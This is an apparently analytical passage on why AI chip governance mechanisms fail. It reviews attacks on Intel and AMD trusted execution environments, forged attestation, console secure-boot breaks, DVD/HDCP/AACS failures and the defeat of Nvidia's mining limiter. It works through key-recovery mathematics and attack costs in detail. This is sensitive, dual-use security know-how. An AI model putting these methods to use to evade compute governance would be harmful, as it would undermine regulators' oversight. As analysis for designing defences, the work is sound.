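Battering RAM does more to undermine a proof because it can break an assumption built into tools that verify C code. These tools assume that a variable set to 5 stays at 5 until the program changes it. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then redirects some addresses to other parts of memory. If an attacker can redirect a variable's address this way, its value can change without the program changing it, and verified code may do things its proof rules out.

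Careful programming doesn't stop TEE.fail either. On AMD's chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a routine in the widely used OpenSSL library whose running time doesn't depend on the key. The proofs about DICE* rule out leaks through timing and memory addresses, but they don't cover leaks through repeated ciphertexts. A proof could cover these too if its model included an attacker who reads the memory bus. For that proof to succeed, the program would have to mix fresh random numbers into the secret values it writes to memory.

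### The manufacturers' position

Intel and AMD both say these attacks are outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel says its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against altered or replayed data, when the attacker has physical access. It therefore did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It recommends an integrity-checking mode, available on its newer server processors, as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel maintained its position in *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement issued when that attack became public. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

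Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic at present.

A governance mechanism might not have to wait, because the protection Intel gave up was hard to provide for a terabyte of memory, and a licence checker and meter need far less than the 512 megabytes the older design could encrypt. They could probably keep their secrets in on-chip memory and send nothing sensitive over an exposed bus.

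### What a stolen key does to attestation

Intel certifies a key for each processor, which is used to certify the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted one of these processor keys from a machine that Intel's verification system rated fully up to date. They could then sign a report about any software, on any computer, even with no protection running. According to the forum post, a report they forged with nonsensical measurements received Intel's highest trust rating.

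A remote checker infers from a valid signature that a genuine processor signed the report, from the report that the approved firmware is running, and from the firmware's verification that it will enforce the rule. A stolen signing key breaks the first inference, and the other two depend on it. An attacker with the key can copy the verified firmware's measurements into a report and sign it, without finding a flaw in the firmware or even running it. Extending the proof to all 108 functions would not prevent this attack.

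When an Nvidia GPU is attached to a trust domain, the checker receives two reports, one from TDX about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer, and passed Nvidia's attestation while running their workload unprotected. They did this without extracting a key from the GPU. The researchers, quoted by SecurityWeek, explain that Nvidia's system uses the confidential virtual machine as its "trust anchor".

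This attack doesn't break a location check in which the GPU signs the landmark's challenge with its own key. The H100's memory is inside the chip package, so a device made for memory modules won't fit between the memory and the GPU die. An attacker would have to open the package, as in the attacks that Gu and colleagues excluded from their account of the H100.

A stolen Intel key weakens mechanisms that rely on the host. Fleet Intelligence's agent runs on the owner's server, where the owner can alter it. An obvious remedy would be to run the agent inside a trust domain and attest to it, but an owner with a stolen key could run an altered agent and sign a report that the original was running.

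Keys can also leak without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracts the root seed of a chip's attestation keys. AMD derives these keys partly from the firmware version, so that a chip with old firmware can't pass for an updated one. An attacker with the seed can work out the key for any firmware version. The attack exploits a flaw in how the security processor decrypts firmware and another in the rules that control access to the chip's fuses. Verification could plausibly have caught both if the proof had covered the fuse controller as well as the firmware.

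Counters outside the processor are at risk too. AMD and Intel systems can protect against rollback with a counter that is only supposed to go up, stored in a separate flash chip. *Hello Again* (2026) reports attacks on these counters that used another custom interposer and let an attacker make unlimited guesses at a Windows login PIN. Some flash chips leak the key that protects the counter. On AMD systems, a flaw in how the processor uses the counter makes the attack possible even if the flash chip is sound. A licence lock that kept its last licence number in such a chip could accept old licences again, which is a good reason to pay for fuses on the processor itself.

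### The cost of defeating 10,000 chips

If reports are checked only for a signature from some genuine Intel processor, the owner can use one stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. If a register lists every chip and the regulator requires a report from each, a stolen key works only for the chip it came from, so an owner who wants to hide 10,000 chips needs 10,000 keys.

Suppose an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* for each chip it is used on. The total for *m* chips is

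$$T(m) = F + c\,m$$

The figures below are illustrative. The laboratory method reads a key out of the silicon, the board-level method uses a cheap, reusable device and takes a technician about an hour, and the software method runs automatically.

| Method | Development | Each chip | One key is enough | 10,000 keys needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $5 million | $50,000 | $5.05 million | $505 million |
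| Board-level | $1 million | $100 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Software | $2 million | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |

Requiring a separate answer from each chip makes the laboratory attack 100 times as expensive. If the chips cost $30,000 each, extracting the keys would cost the owner more than the chips did. At two days a chip, one laboratory would also need about 55 years to extract all the keys.

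The same register only doubles the cost of the board-level attack, which five technicians could finish in a year, and adds nothing to the cost of the software attack. Ansari's argument that even a state couldn't edit thousands of chips one by one therefore holds only if every cheaper method fails. Verification can help remove the software attack, but removing the board-level attack requires keeping secrets off exposed wires or making those wires hard to reach.

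A licence lock has the same two kinds of weakness. An attacker has to repeat a glitch on every chip, and perhaps at every restart, but can defeat the locks on the whole fleet at once by stealing the regulator's signing key, even if each chip has its own secret.

### Enclosures

To stop an attack like TEE.fail, a tamper-responding enclosure would have to surround the memory modules and their wiring as well as the processor, unless the sensitive data never left the chip. The enclosure would also have to work while the power was off, because the owner can choose when to attack.

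Ansari considers one enclosed processor easier to protect than Petrie's scattered security blocks, though it creates a single point of failure. He would reserve it for cases that need high assurance and use existing performance counters where companies cooperate. His view is an engineering judgement, and nobody seems to have published a test of such an enclosure around a working AI accelerator. Banks use small security modules that erase their keys when opened, but those produce far less heat than the 1,200-watt chips a flexHEG enclosure would have to cool.

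### Inspection and custody

Since the attacks became public, companies that rely on trusted execution environments have mostly turned to checking who has the machine. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors in known, physically secure places. According to the forum post, every blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so. This shows that the networks considered attestation alone insufficient, but it doesn't show that the restrictions would stop a determined insider.

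*TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation endorse the machines it controls. Intel has specified a similar scheme, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its custody. These schemes suit customers who trust the physical security at a company like Google more than they trust a stranger running a server at home. In chip governance, the operator may be the attacker and also employs the guards, so an inspector who answers to the regulator would have to make the endorsement instead. In the Proof of Cloud project, human witnesses already confirm where each processor is, but according to the forum post, checking processors one at a time doesn't scale.

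Using location to protect keys is also somewhat circular. A remote location check is trustworthy only if the chip's key is secret, so it can't show that nobody has stolen the key, and somebody has to visit the chip in person instead.

As with sampling at the factory, visits work much better against attacks that the owner has to repeat on many machines. If inspectors examine 100 of 10,000 machines at random and can always recognise a machine the owner has opened, they will almost certainly catch him if he has opened 1,000, but they have only a 1% chance of catching him if he needed to open just one. The machines also need seals, because an attacker can remove an interposer when he has finished.

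Elod points out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, that someone could extract a second-hand processor's key months or years before a data centre installs it. Locking the server room afterwards wouldn't help. A governed chip therefore needs to be sealed at the factory or given a new key once it is under seal.

### Revoking keys

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, and checks like the one in Nvidia's attestation will then reject reports signed with it. But it is hard to know which keys to revoke, because a forged signature is mathematically identical to a genuine one. The regulator might notice if the same chip seemed to answer from two distant places at once, but a careful owner would switch off the original chip to avoid this.

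Intel's custody scheme would make recovery easier. Resetting a processor to its factory state gives it a new identifier, so endorsements of the old one stop applying. According to the forum post, Intel hasn't yet released the tools for this. A reset also doesn't repair the hardware, so an owner who still has the machine and a $1,000 interposer could extract the new key in another 15 minutes.

The regulator could instead reject every processor of a vulnerable generation. That would deal with keys stolen without anyone noticing, but it would also reject processors belonging to honest owners. If licences depended on attestation, the regulator would have to choose between stopping honest owners' chips and continuing to accept reports that might be forged.

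## Game consoles and AMD processors: how secure boot failed

Researchers attacked TDX to test it, but game consoles have faced attacks from their own customers for much longer. Microsoft subsidised the original Xbox and made its money on games, so it wanted to stop owners from running Linux, unlicensed software or copied discs. It relied on secure boot to do this, although the attacker kept the machine at home and could take it apart. A governance mechanism faces much the same problem of securing hardware that the attacker physically controls.

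The early record is poor. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, December 2010) listed how long the protection on a range of closed devices had lasted. Excluding the PlayStation 3, it gave figures for eleven broken devices, of which six had lasted three months or less and none had lasted more than a year. These figures measure the time to the first public break, so they miss any earlier break that was kept secret.

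The table covers four consoles and a flaw in AMD's processors. Between them, the failures involve all five layers of the trusted computing base.

| Device | Released | Broken | Fix for devices already sold | Layer that failed | Would verification have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Xbox | Late 2001 | 2002, by Andrew Huang | No | Physical chip, then specification and hardware model | Not the exposed wires, but some of the other flaws |
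| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | December 2010, by the group fail0verflow | No | Keys | Not by a proof about the console |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018, by Katherine Temkin and the ReSwitched group | No | Code | Yes |
| Xbox One | 2013 | March 2026, by Markus Gaasedelen | No, but later models resist the attack | Physical chip | Only with an accurate model of faults |
| AMD Zen processors | From 2017 | Disclosed February 2025, by Google | Yes, if the owner installs it | Specification | Not by a proof about the code alone |

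### The original Xbox

Anyone who replaces the flash memory chip in an ordinary PC can control how it starts. To prevent this on the Xbox, which was built mostly from PC parts, Microsoft put a 512-byte boot program in read-only memory inside the southbridge, a chip that connects the processor to slower devices. The program decrypted a larger loader from flash memory and started it. But the processor had to fetch the program, including the decryption key, unencrypted over wires on the circuit board. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, reports that Microsoft's developers thought this connection was too fast for anyone to tap.

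*Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002) describes how Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, read the Xbox's secret key by tapping exposed wires inside the console. Commercial equipment for this cost more than $25,000, so Huang designed his own in three weeks of spare time, at about $50 a board. He needed to read the key only once, because every Xbox contained the same one. Formally verifying the boot program would not have prevented the attack, because the program did what its designers intended. More than 20 years later, the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks exploited exposed wires in a similar way.

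The program also had flaws that a proof could have exposed. It was supposed to run only Microsoft's loader, and it checked this by looking at the last four bytes after decryption. The cipher was RC4, which decrypts each byte separately:

$$p_i = c_i \oplus z_i$$

Here *c*ᵢ is the encrypted byte at position *i*, *p*ᵢ is the decrypted byte, and *z*ᵢ depends only on the key and the position. Changing an early byte therefore doesn't affect the last four bytes, and the check accepts the altered loader. According to Steil, an older version of the program used a different cipher, in which changing a byte also affected the bytes after it, and Microsoft swapped the ciphers without noticing the difference. Any attempt to prove that the program ran only Microsoft's loader would have failed because of this flaw.

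Another flaw would have been easier to miss. If the check failed, the program was supposed to halt the processor by running past the highest memory address. AMD's processors halt when they do this, but Intel's continue from address zero, where an attacker could have put their own instructions. Microsoft had switched from AMD to Intel during development. A proof based on AMD's processor would have succeeded, but it would not have applied to the consoles Microsoft sold.

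Microsoft responded by discarding thousands of southbridge chips and making new ones with a second check, which computed a hash using TEA, another small cipher. TEA was known to be unsafe for hashing, because flipping a certain pair of bits leaves the result unchanged. The Xbox Linux Project extracted the new boot program within days of getting the new consoles. Replacing the chips again would have cost too much, so Microsoft left the remaining flaws in place. Steil blames many of the mistakes on saving money. For example, a proper signature check would not fit in 512 bytes, and a bigger ROM would have cost more.

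Microsoft also had trouble with rollback. Hackers found a bug in how the console's menu program handled fonts. When Microsoft fixed it, the hackers reinstalled the old version, which still had a valid signature. Microsoft blocked that version, so the hackers used a second signed program with the same bug. After Microsoft blocked that one too, they found a third, which Microsoft couldn't block because its online games needed it. A minimum version number for one program would not have solved this, because Microsoft had to block every signed program with the bug. PlayStation 3 owners later undid one of Sony's fixes by using a leaked service program to return to older firmware.

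### The PlayStation 3 and a repeated random number

Bushing and marcan belonged to fail0verflow, which presented its attack on the PlayStation 3 on 29 December 2010. The group first exploited a memory error in the console's loaders, the programs that decrypt and start other software. A loader copied a list of revoked programs into memory without checking the length stated in the list, so an overlong list could overwrite the loader. Trying to prove the loaders memory-safe would have exposed this error. The group obtained decryption keys by exploiting it, but still needed Sony's private key to sign its own software.

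Sony signed its software with ECDSA, the scheme mentioned earlier for location replies. To sign a file, Sony computed its hash *e* and chose a secret number *t*, which must be random and different for every signature. With *k* as the private key, the signature is a pair of numbers:

$$R = (tG)_x, \qquad S = \frac{e + kR}{t} \pmod N$$

*G* is a fixed point on a curve, (*tG*)ₓ is the first coordinate of the point reached by adding *G* to itself *t* times, and *N* is a public number. *S* is calculated using remainders after division by *N*. Nobody knows a practical way to compute *t* from *R*, so a single signature gives an attacker one usable equation with two unknowns, *t* and *k*, which the attacker can't solve.

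Sony used the same *t* repeatedly. Two signatures with the same *t* also have the same *R*, which gives two equations in the same two unknowns:

$$tS_1 = e_1 + kR, \qquad tS_2 = e_2 + kR \pmod N$$

Subtracting one from the other removes *k*, and substituting *t* back into the first equation gives the private key:

$$t = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{S_1 - S_2}, \qquad k = \frac{tS_1 - e_1}{R} \pmod N$$

For example, suppose that *N* = 23 and *R* = 3, and that two files have hashes 10 and 4 and signatures *S*₁ = 20 and *S*₂ = 5. Then 15*t* must leave a remainder of 6 when divided by 23, so *t* = 5, because 15 × 5 = 75 = 3 × 23 + 6. Next, (5 × 20 − 10)/3 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 23, so the private key is 7. Real keys are about 50 digits long, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer almost no time.

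In an online discussion a few days later, Grieu (2011) wrote that the bug was in the code that produced the signatures. Another participant quoted a comment that each signing key seemed to have its own fixed *t*, as though Sony thought *t* was part of the key. The hacker George Hotz published the console's root key four days after the talk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Sony couldn't update or revoke the two loaders at the root of the console's security, so it couldn't repair the consoles already sold.

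A proof that the console ran only software with valid signatures would still have held after the break, because signatures made with the stolen key are valid. The mistake was in Sony's signing tool. Even that tool could have been proved correct with the mistake in place, if the specification required only that every signature pass the console's check. The specification also needed to require that *t*, the secret number used in each signature, be unpredictable and never repeated. Some newer schemes compute *t* from the private key and the file, an ordinary calculation that a proof can cover.

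This mistake would be more dangerous in a governed chip because the chip does its own signing. If the chip does some of the ECDSA arithmetic in advance to answer location challenges faster, it has to choose *t* beforehand and store it. An owner who can cut the power and restore the stored values may then cause the chip to use the same *t* for two different challenges, which would reveal its key. The proof would need to show that the chip permanently discards each *t* before releasing the signature. The licence counter has the same kind of rollback problem.

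### The Nintendo Switch and its boot ROM

On 23 April 2018, 13 months after the Switch went on sale, Katherine Temkin and the ReSwitched group disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of its processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1. SC Magazine reported that it was a coding mistake in the ROM's USB recovery mode, which can load software from an attached computer. The code did not check a length supplied by the computer, so it could copy more data than the destination could hold. This let the owner run their own code before the chip locked itself down.

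Nintendo had shipped about 15 million consoles, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*, and none of them could receive a new ROM. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) lists Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield among other products with the same chip. Neowin reported that the flaw affected Tegra chips made before the X2, so Nvidia had probably carried the code over from one generation to the next.

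Of these failures, this one is the clearest case for formal verification, because the flaw was an ordinary memory error in a small program that nobody could patch. SPARK's less demanding level of proof would have exposed it without anyone having to specify what secure boot is supposed to do. AdaCore announced Nvidia's move to SPARK the following year.

But the proof would have had to cover the whole ROM, because the error was in code for receiving data over USB, which an engineer might not have considered part of the signature check. If Nvidia had verified only the routine that checks signatures, the proof would have been correct but the flaw would have remained.

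Others may have found the flaw too. On the day Temkin published, fail0verflow posted a teaser for its own way of modifying the Switch.

### The Xbox One's twelve years

Microsoft designed a custom processor with AMD for the Xbox One, released in 2013. Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security, explained in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that the design treated everything read from flash memory, the hard disk or even main memory as untrustworthy. It therefore avoided the kind of assumption about exposed wires that had let attackers break the first Xbox. When Chen gave his talk, almost six years after the console's release, no one had broken it to enable piracy or cheating.

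In March 2026, the press reported that Gaasedelen had hacked the Xbox One. The reports are credible. The abstract of his talk, *Hacking the Xbox One* (RE//verse, 2026), describes an attack on the console's boot ROM, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives technical details. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), a post by the well-known security expert Schneier, also treats the attack as genuine.

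Gaasedelen used fault injection. One timed drop in voltage left memory protection switched off, and a second made the processor jump to data he had supplied. The ROM had several defences, including random delays that made the drops hard to time. Each fault worked about 1% of the time, so both worked in about one attempt in 10,000, and finding suitable settings could take millions of restarts. The attack gives full control before the console checks any signatures, and Microsoft can't patch the ROM.

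The attack works only on the original 2013 Xbox One, according to *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Falls After 12 Years* (The Daily Perspective, 2026). Weston's slides, *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), show that Microsoft had already added glitch protection to a later model, the Xbox One X, eight years before anyone published an attack.

An ordinary proof would not have caught this weakness, but a proof against a specification that allows for two faults, like the one discussed for OpenTitan, might have. The ROM contains only about 19 kilobytes of code, so a computer could plausibly try a very large number of fault pairs. But a fault model limited to skipped instructions might not include the second glitch, which corrupted values that the processor was restoring after a copy.

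The design partly explains those 12 years. Microsoft protected the games, the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware separately, and changed the encryption keys between versions, so breaking one version didn't let a hacker decrypt or run the next. Only the boot ROM lacked this fallback, and Microsoft kept it small and reviewed it heavily.

Attackers' weak motives probably also helped protect the console. Commenters on Hacker News argue that few people had a reason to attack it, because many of its games were also available on PCs and Microsoft offered an official developer mode for running their own software. These are only opinions, but older consoles fit the pattern. Sony let owners install Linux on the first PlayStation 3s, and the console went four years without a major break. Counting from when Sony began to close the console to Linux, bushing and colleagues found that it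 lasted 12 months, about the same as the Xbox 360. A member of the team wrote on Slashdot (2010) that hackers had known almost nothing about the console ten months before the talk. Steil notes that Linux developers left the PlayStation 2 alone because Sony supported Linux on it.

The Xbox One's design clearly helped keep it secure, though nobody can tell how many of the 12 years were due to the design rather than to weak motives for attacking it. Even a serious attempt was hard. Gaasedelen had to develop new tools to see what the chip was doing, and the attack he found was still difficult. AI chip governance can't weaken the motive to attack by offering a developer mode, because the owner wants exactly what the lock forbids. The chips are also worth far more than a console.

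### AMD's microcode signatures

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some instructions. AMD issues microcode patches to fix faults, and the processor is supposed to accept only patches that AMD has signed. In September 2024, Google's security researchers told AMD that they could bypass this check using a flaw they called EntrySign. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected.

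Signature schemes usually sign a short hash of a file. This is safe only if nobody can find a different file with the same hash. AMD used CMAC, a function for a different job, in which two parties who share a secret key check that nobody else has altered their messages. In simplified form, CMAC processes a message one block at a time:

$$X_i = E_K(X_{i-1} \oplus M_i)$$

*M*ᵢ is the next block, *E*<sub>K</sub> is encryption with the key *K*, and the last *X* is the result. Predicting how a change to one block will affect the result requires *K*. Anyone who has *K* can compute every step, so they can alter a message and then choose another block that cancels the effect.

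All the processors had to compute the same result, so they all contained the same key, *K*, and reading it from one would have exposed them all. Google's researchers instead recognised the key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes them as saying that AMD had used an example key from a US government standard and kept it until at least Zen 4. They could produce new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's, as well as altered patches that matched a genuine signature. Microsoft made a similar mistake in both versions of the original Xbox by using a cipher as a hash function.

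If AMD had proved its code correct, the theorem would have been something like the first line below, where *H* is the function AMD used as a hash. What AMD wanted was the second:

$$\text{Loads}(p) \Rightarrow \text{AMD signed } H(p)$$

$$\text{Loads}(p) \Rightarrow \text{AMD signed } p$$

Code that implemented AMD's design perfectly would have accepted only patches whose hash AMD had signed, but it would still have accepted a forged patch with the same hash as a genuine one. Proving that the processor accepts only AMD's patches requires assuming that nobody can find two patches with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are far more possible patches than hashes. Cryptographers can only assume that finding a pair is infeasible, and that assumption is false for CMAC with a known key.

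Verifying the whole design might have exposed the flaw, because the engineers would have had to write this assumption down. VRASED's security claim, for example, explicitly states its assumption about HMAC. Solar Designer thinks AMD probably didn't realise that the key's secrecy mattered. A cryptographer reading the assumption would have seen the problem immediately, but a proof assistant would have accepted it as an axiom, so catching the mistake would still have depended on a human reviewer.

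AMD could fix this flaw, but the console makers could not fix theirs. AMD changed the check to use a secure hash function, and updated its separate security processor so that the new check is in place before the main processor can load a bad patch. It sent the fix to its customers in December 2024. A PC maker apparently published the fix by accident in January 2025, and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February. A complete fix requires new start-up firmware from the computer's manufacturer.

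The fix protects owners who install it, but the owner of a governed chip could decline the update. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025), an attacker needs administrator privileges to exploit the flaw, and that owner already has them. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes researchers who still load their own microcode on unpatched machines. In a mailing-list exchange archived by Openwall (2025), one of the flaw's discoverers wasn't yet sure whether an attacker could defeat the fix by returning to an older version. A regulator would need rollback protection and reports that the owner couldn't forge with altered microcode.

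Altered microcode also undermines proofs about machine code, because the owner can change what some of the instructions do.

### Whether the record carries over to states

States can afford attacks that console hackers couldn't. Huang considered opening the Xbox's southbridge and reading the boot program with an electron microscope, but decided this was too difficult and expensive. A state's failure-analysis laboratory could do it, and the state could pay a team to spend years on work no hobbyist would take on. If one researcher could eventually break the Xbox One, a state could probably have done it much sooner.

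A state that wants to train large models also has to defeat thousands of chips, and the attacks differ greatly in how well they scale. Once Hotz had published the PlayStation 3 key, breaking each further console cost practically nothing. EntrySign needs only software on each machine. The Switch attack required the owner to connect a computer at start-up. The original Xbox needed a small extra chip, which eventually took minutes to install. The Xbox One attack is the most expensive to repeat because it requires equipment on every circuit board.

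The attack could be practical on a large cluster despite its low success rate. If each attempt took one second, the attack would take just under three hours per chip on average. With equipment on every board, all 10,000 chips in a cluster would be running after about 27 hours, and they might then go weeks without a restart. This assumes that settings found on one chip work on the others. If they don't, the owner might need hundreds of thousands of restarts to tune the attack for each chip. An inspector could also see the modified boards.

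A console owner rarely has to convince anyone that his machine is unmodified. A governed chip may have to send regular attestations, so an owner who modified it would also have to hide the change. Attestation would help against a break like the PlayStation 3's. An owner with the manufacturer's signing key could make the chip start altered firmware, but measured boot would record a hash that wasn't on the regulator's list. Attestation would help much less against breaks like those of the Switch and the Xbox One, where the attacker controls the code that does the measuring. He might be able to make that code record the approved firmware's hash while the chip runs his own firmware.

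Console hackers usually publish what they find, and manufacturers can then correct the next version of the chip. A state would keep the flaw to itself, so the manufacturer might go on selling chips with the same ROM for years. But a state working in secret can't openly ask outsiders for help, although it can read whatever they publish. Steil thinks the original Xbox was hacked quickly partly because Linux developers, amateur programmers and software pirates all worked on it and used one another's results.

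Governed chips would probably get less of this public scrutiny, because few hobbyists can spend $30,000 on a chip to take apart. A long period without a published break would therefore be weaker evidence of security than it was for the Xbox One. A manufacturer could compensate by giving sample chips to independent teams and paying them to attack the boot ROM before mass production, while it can still change the design.

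## DVDs, HDCP and Nvidia's mining limiter: restrictions that failed outside the boot code

Console hackers mostly had to get past secure boot. Digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what an owner may do with a film or a device, has also failed in ways unrelated to boot code. The closest precedent for a governed AI chip is the DRM that Nvidia put on its graphics cards in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining.

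### DVD encryption

Since about 1996, film studios have encrypted DVDs with the Content Scramble System (CSS). Each disc has its own key and carries about 400 encrypted copies of that key, one for each player key that the industry's licensing body could issue. A manufacturer puts the same player key in many of its players. The player uses this key to decrypt its copy of the disc key, then uses the disc key to decrypt the film.

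In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian programmer, and two people who remain anonymous released DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. It relied on a player key from a software player for PCs. Each DVD holds copies of its disc key encrypted with different player keys, so the licensing body could have left the copy for that player off future discs. But then honest customers with the same player couldn't have watched new films. Leaving it off would also have achieved very little, because the keys were only 40 bits long and the cipher was weak. Within weeks a programmer showed that an ordinary PC could find a disc's key in under 20 seconds without any player key. The PC could then use the disc key and its encrypted copies to work out the other player keys.

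Formal verification would not have protected CSS, the DVD encryption scheme. A software player has to keep its key in the PC's memory, which the PC's owner can read even if the player has no bugs. The cipher itself was also weak, even when implemented perfectly.

### The HDCP master key

Intel developed High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) to encrypt video on its way from a player to a screen. Every device has its own keys, so the licensing body can revoke one device without affecting the rest. But in the original version, all the keys came from a single secret, a symmetric 40 × 40 table of numbers called *M*.

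Each device has a public identifier *v*, which is a list of 40 bits, and 40 secret numbers *k* = *Mv*. When devices A and B connect, they exchange identifiers. Each device then adds up whichever of its own secret numbers the other's identifier selects. Both get the same total because *M* is symmetric:

$$v_B^{\mathsf T} k_A = v_B^{\mathsf T} M v_A = v_A^{\mathsf T} M v_B = v_A^{\mathsf T} k_B$$

(The real calculation keeps only the last 56 bits.)

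A 2 × 2 table is enough to show the weakness. Suppose its rows are (3, 5) and (5, 2). Device A has the identifier (1, 0), so its secret numbers are 3 and 5. Device B has the identifier (0, 1), so its secret numbers are 5 and 2. Each device uses the other's identifier to select one of its own secret numbers. A selects its second number and B selects its first, so both get 5. But anyone who reads the secret numbers out of both devices has the whole table.

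An attacker needs the keys of about 40 devices to calculate the real HDCP table, as cryptographers warned in 2001. In September 2010 somebody posted the table online, and Intel confirmed that it worked. Whoever posted it may have calculated it from device keys or obtained it from an insider.

Revocation is useless after such a leak, because anyone with the table can compute the keys for any valid identifier, and there are about 138 billion of these, each with exactly 20 ones. Verified firmware would have made no difference, because every device was already doing the calculation the design called for. A security proof of the design, however, would have had to assume that no attacker ever gets the keys of 40 devices. A reviewer might have objected to that assumption, as a cryptographer would have objected to AMD's assumption about its hash function.

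### Revocation in AACS

The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray discs, came out in 2005 with 128-bit keys, a standard cipher and a practical way to revoke players. AACS arranges players in a tree so that a disc doesn't have to carry a separately encrypted copy of its key for each one. A billion copies of a 16-byte key would fill 16 of the 25 gigabytes on a basic Blu-ray disc.

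In a simplified version with eight players, there is one key for all eight, one for each half, one for each pair and one for each player. Every player holds the four keys for the groups it belongs to. If hackers publish player 3's keys, the licensing body encrypts the key for new discs three times:

1. with the key for players 5 to 8
2. with the key for players 1 and 2
3. with player 4's own key

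Player 3 has none of these, and the other seven players each have one. Revoking one player out of a billion this way takes about 30 encrypted copies. AACS uses a more efficient version that needs at most 2*r* − 1 copies to revoke *r* players.

By early 2007, hackers had taken keys from software players and published one that decrypted the discs then on sale. The licensing body revoked the affected players' keys, and their users had to install an update before they could watch new discs. This worked because the leaked keys didn't reveal other players' keys. With CSS, one leaked key exposed the others, so revoking it couldn't have protected new discs.

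The recovery was limited, though, because discs already sold stayed open to anyone with the old key, and hackers had the key for the new discs about a week before they went on sale. Verified players would have had the same problem as with DVDs, because the keys were still in the memory of users' PCs.

Revocation works against a player because the player needs something new for every disc. A regulator can similarly cut off a chip that needs regular licences, until the chip's owner bypasses the licence check. After that, the regulator can withhold only repairs, updates and further sales.

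### How Nvidia's mining limiter worked

Ethereum is a cryptocurrency whose miners used to earn money by computing hashes on graphics cards. In early 2021 they were buying cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Nvidia announced that February, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and roughly halve the mining speed. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards with no video output.

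Nvidia didn't say which attributes the drivers checked for, but the mining algorithm is easy to tell apart from a game. Each hash reads 64 blocks of 128 bytes from unpredictable places in a dataset of several gigabytes. At 45 million hashes a second, that is about 370 gigabytes a second, roughly the most the RTX 3060's memory can supply. A driver could plausibly detect mining by checking for heavy, scattered memory reads that continue for minutes.

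Nvidia's limiter covered only Ethereum's mining algorithm. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) mentions early claims that miners had hacked the card, some of which turned out to involve a different cryptocurrency. Ethereum's algorithm was public, and individual miners couldn't change it without producing worthless hashes. AI developers have much more freedom to reorganise a training run, so training would be harder for a limiter to recognise.

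Before the launch, Nvidia said that its limiter could not be hacked. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia later changed this wording to say that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver. Nvidia attributed this to a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware.

### How the limiter failed

| Date | Event | Ethereum mining speed |
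|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 with the limiter | About 50% |
| March 2021 | An Nvidia development driver lifts the limit | Full speed on the RTX 3060 in some configurations |
| May 2021 | Nvidia extends the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining company NiceHash releases a partial workaround | 70% |
| May 2022 | NiceHash releases a full workaround | 100% on most limited cards |
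| Later | NiceHash partly unlocks the two remaining models | 90% |

The first failure came less than three weeks after launch. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* explains that Nvidia had released driver 470.05 to developers, partly to support GPU computing for Linux programs running inside Windows. Early reports said that miners also needed modified firmware, but according to KitGuru, two German technology sites found that the driver alone was enough to bypass the limiter. Notebookcheck reported mining speeds of 25 million hashes a second with the limiter and 45 to 50 million with the new driver.

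An Nvidia spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies, and the cards they had bought still accepted it. A minimum driver version stored on the card could have solved this rollback problem if Nvidia had been able to raise the minimum on cards already sold.

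Verified firmware would not have stopped the driver from working, because the handshake was meant to reject altered drivers and this one came from Nvidia. A theorem that the card accepts only Nvidia's drivers would still have been true. To rule out the failure, Nvidia would have had to prove the stronger claim that the card limits mining under every driver it accepts. That would have required either moving the limiter from the driver into verified firmware or refusing to sign any driver without a proof that its limiter works.

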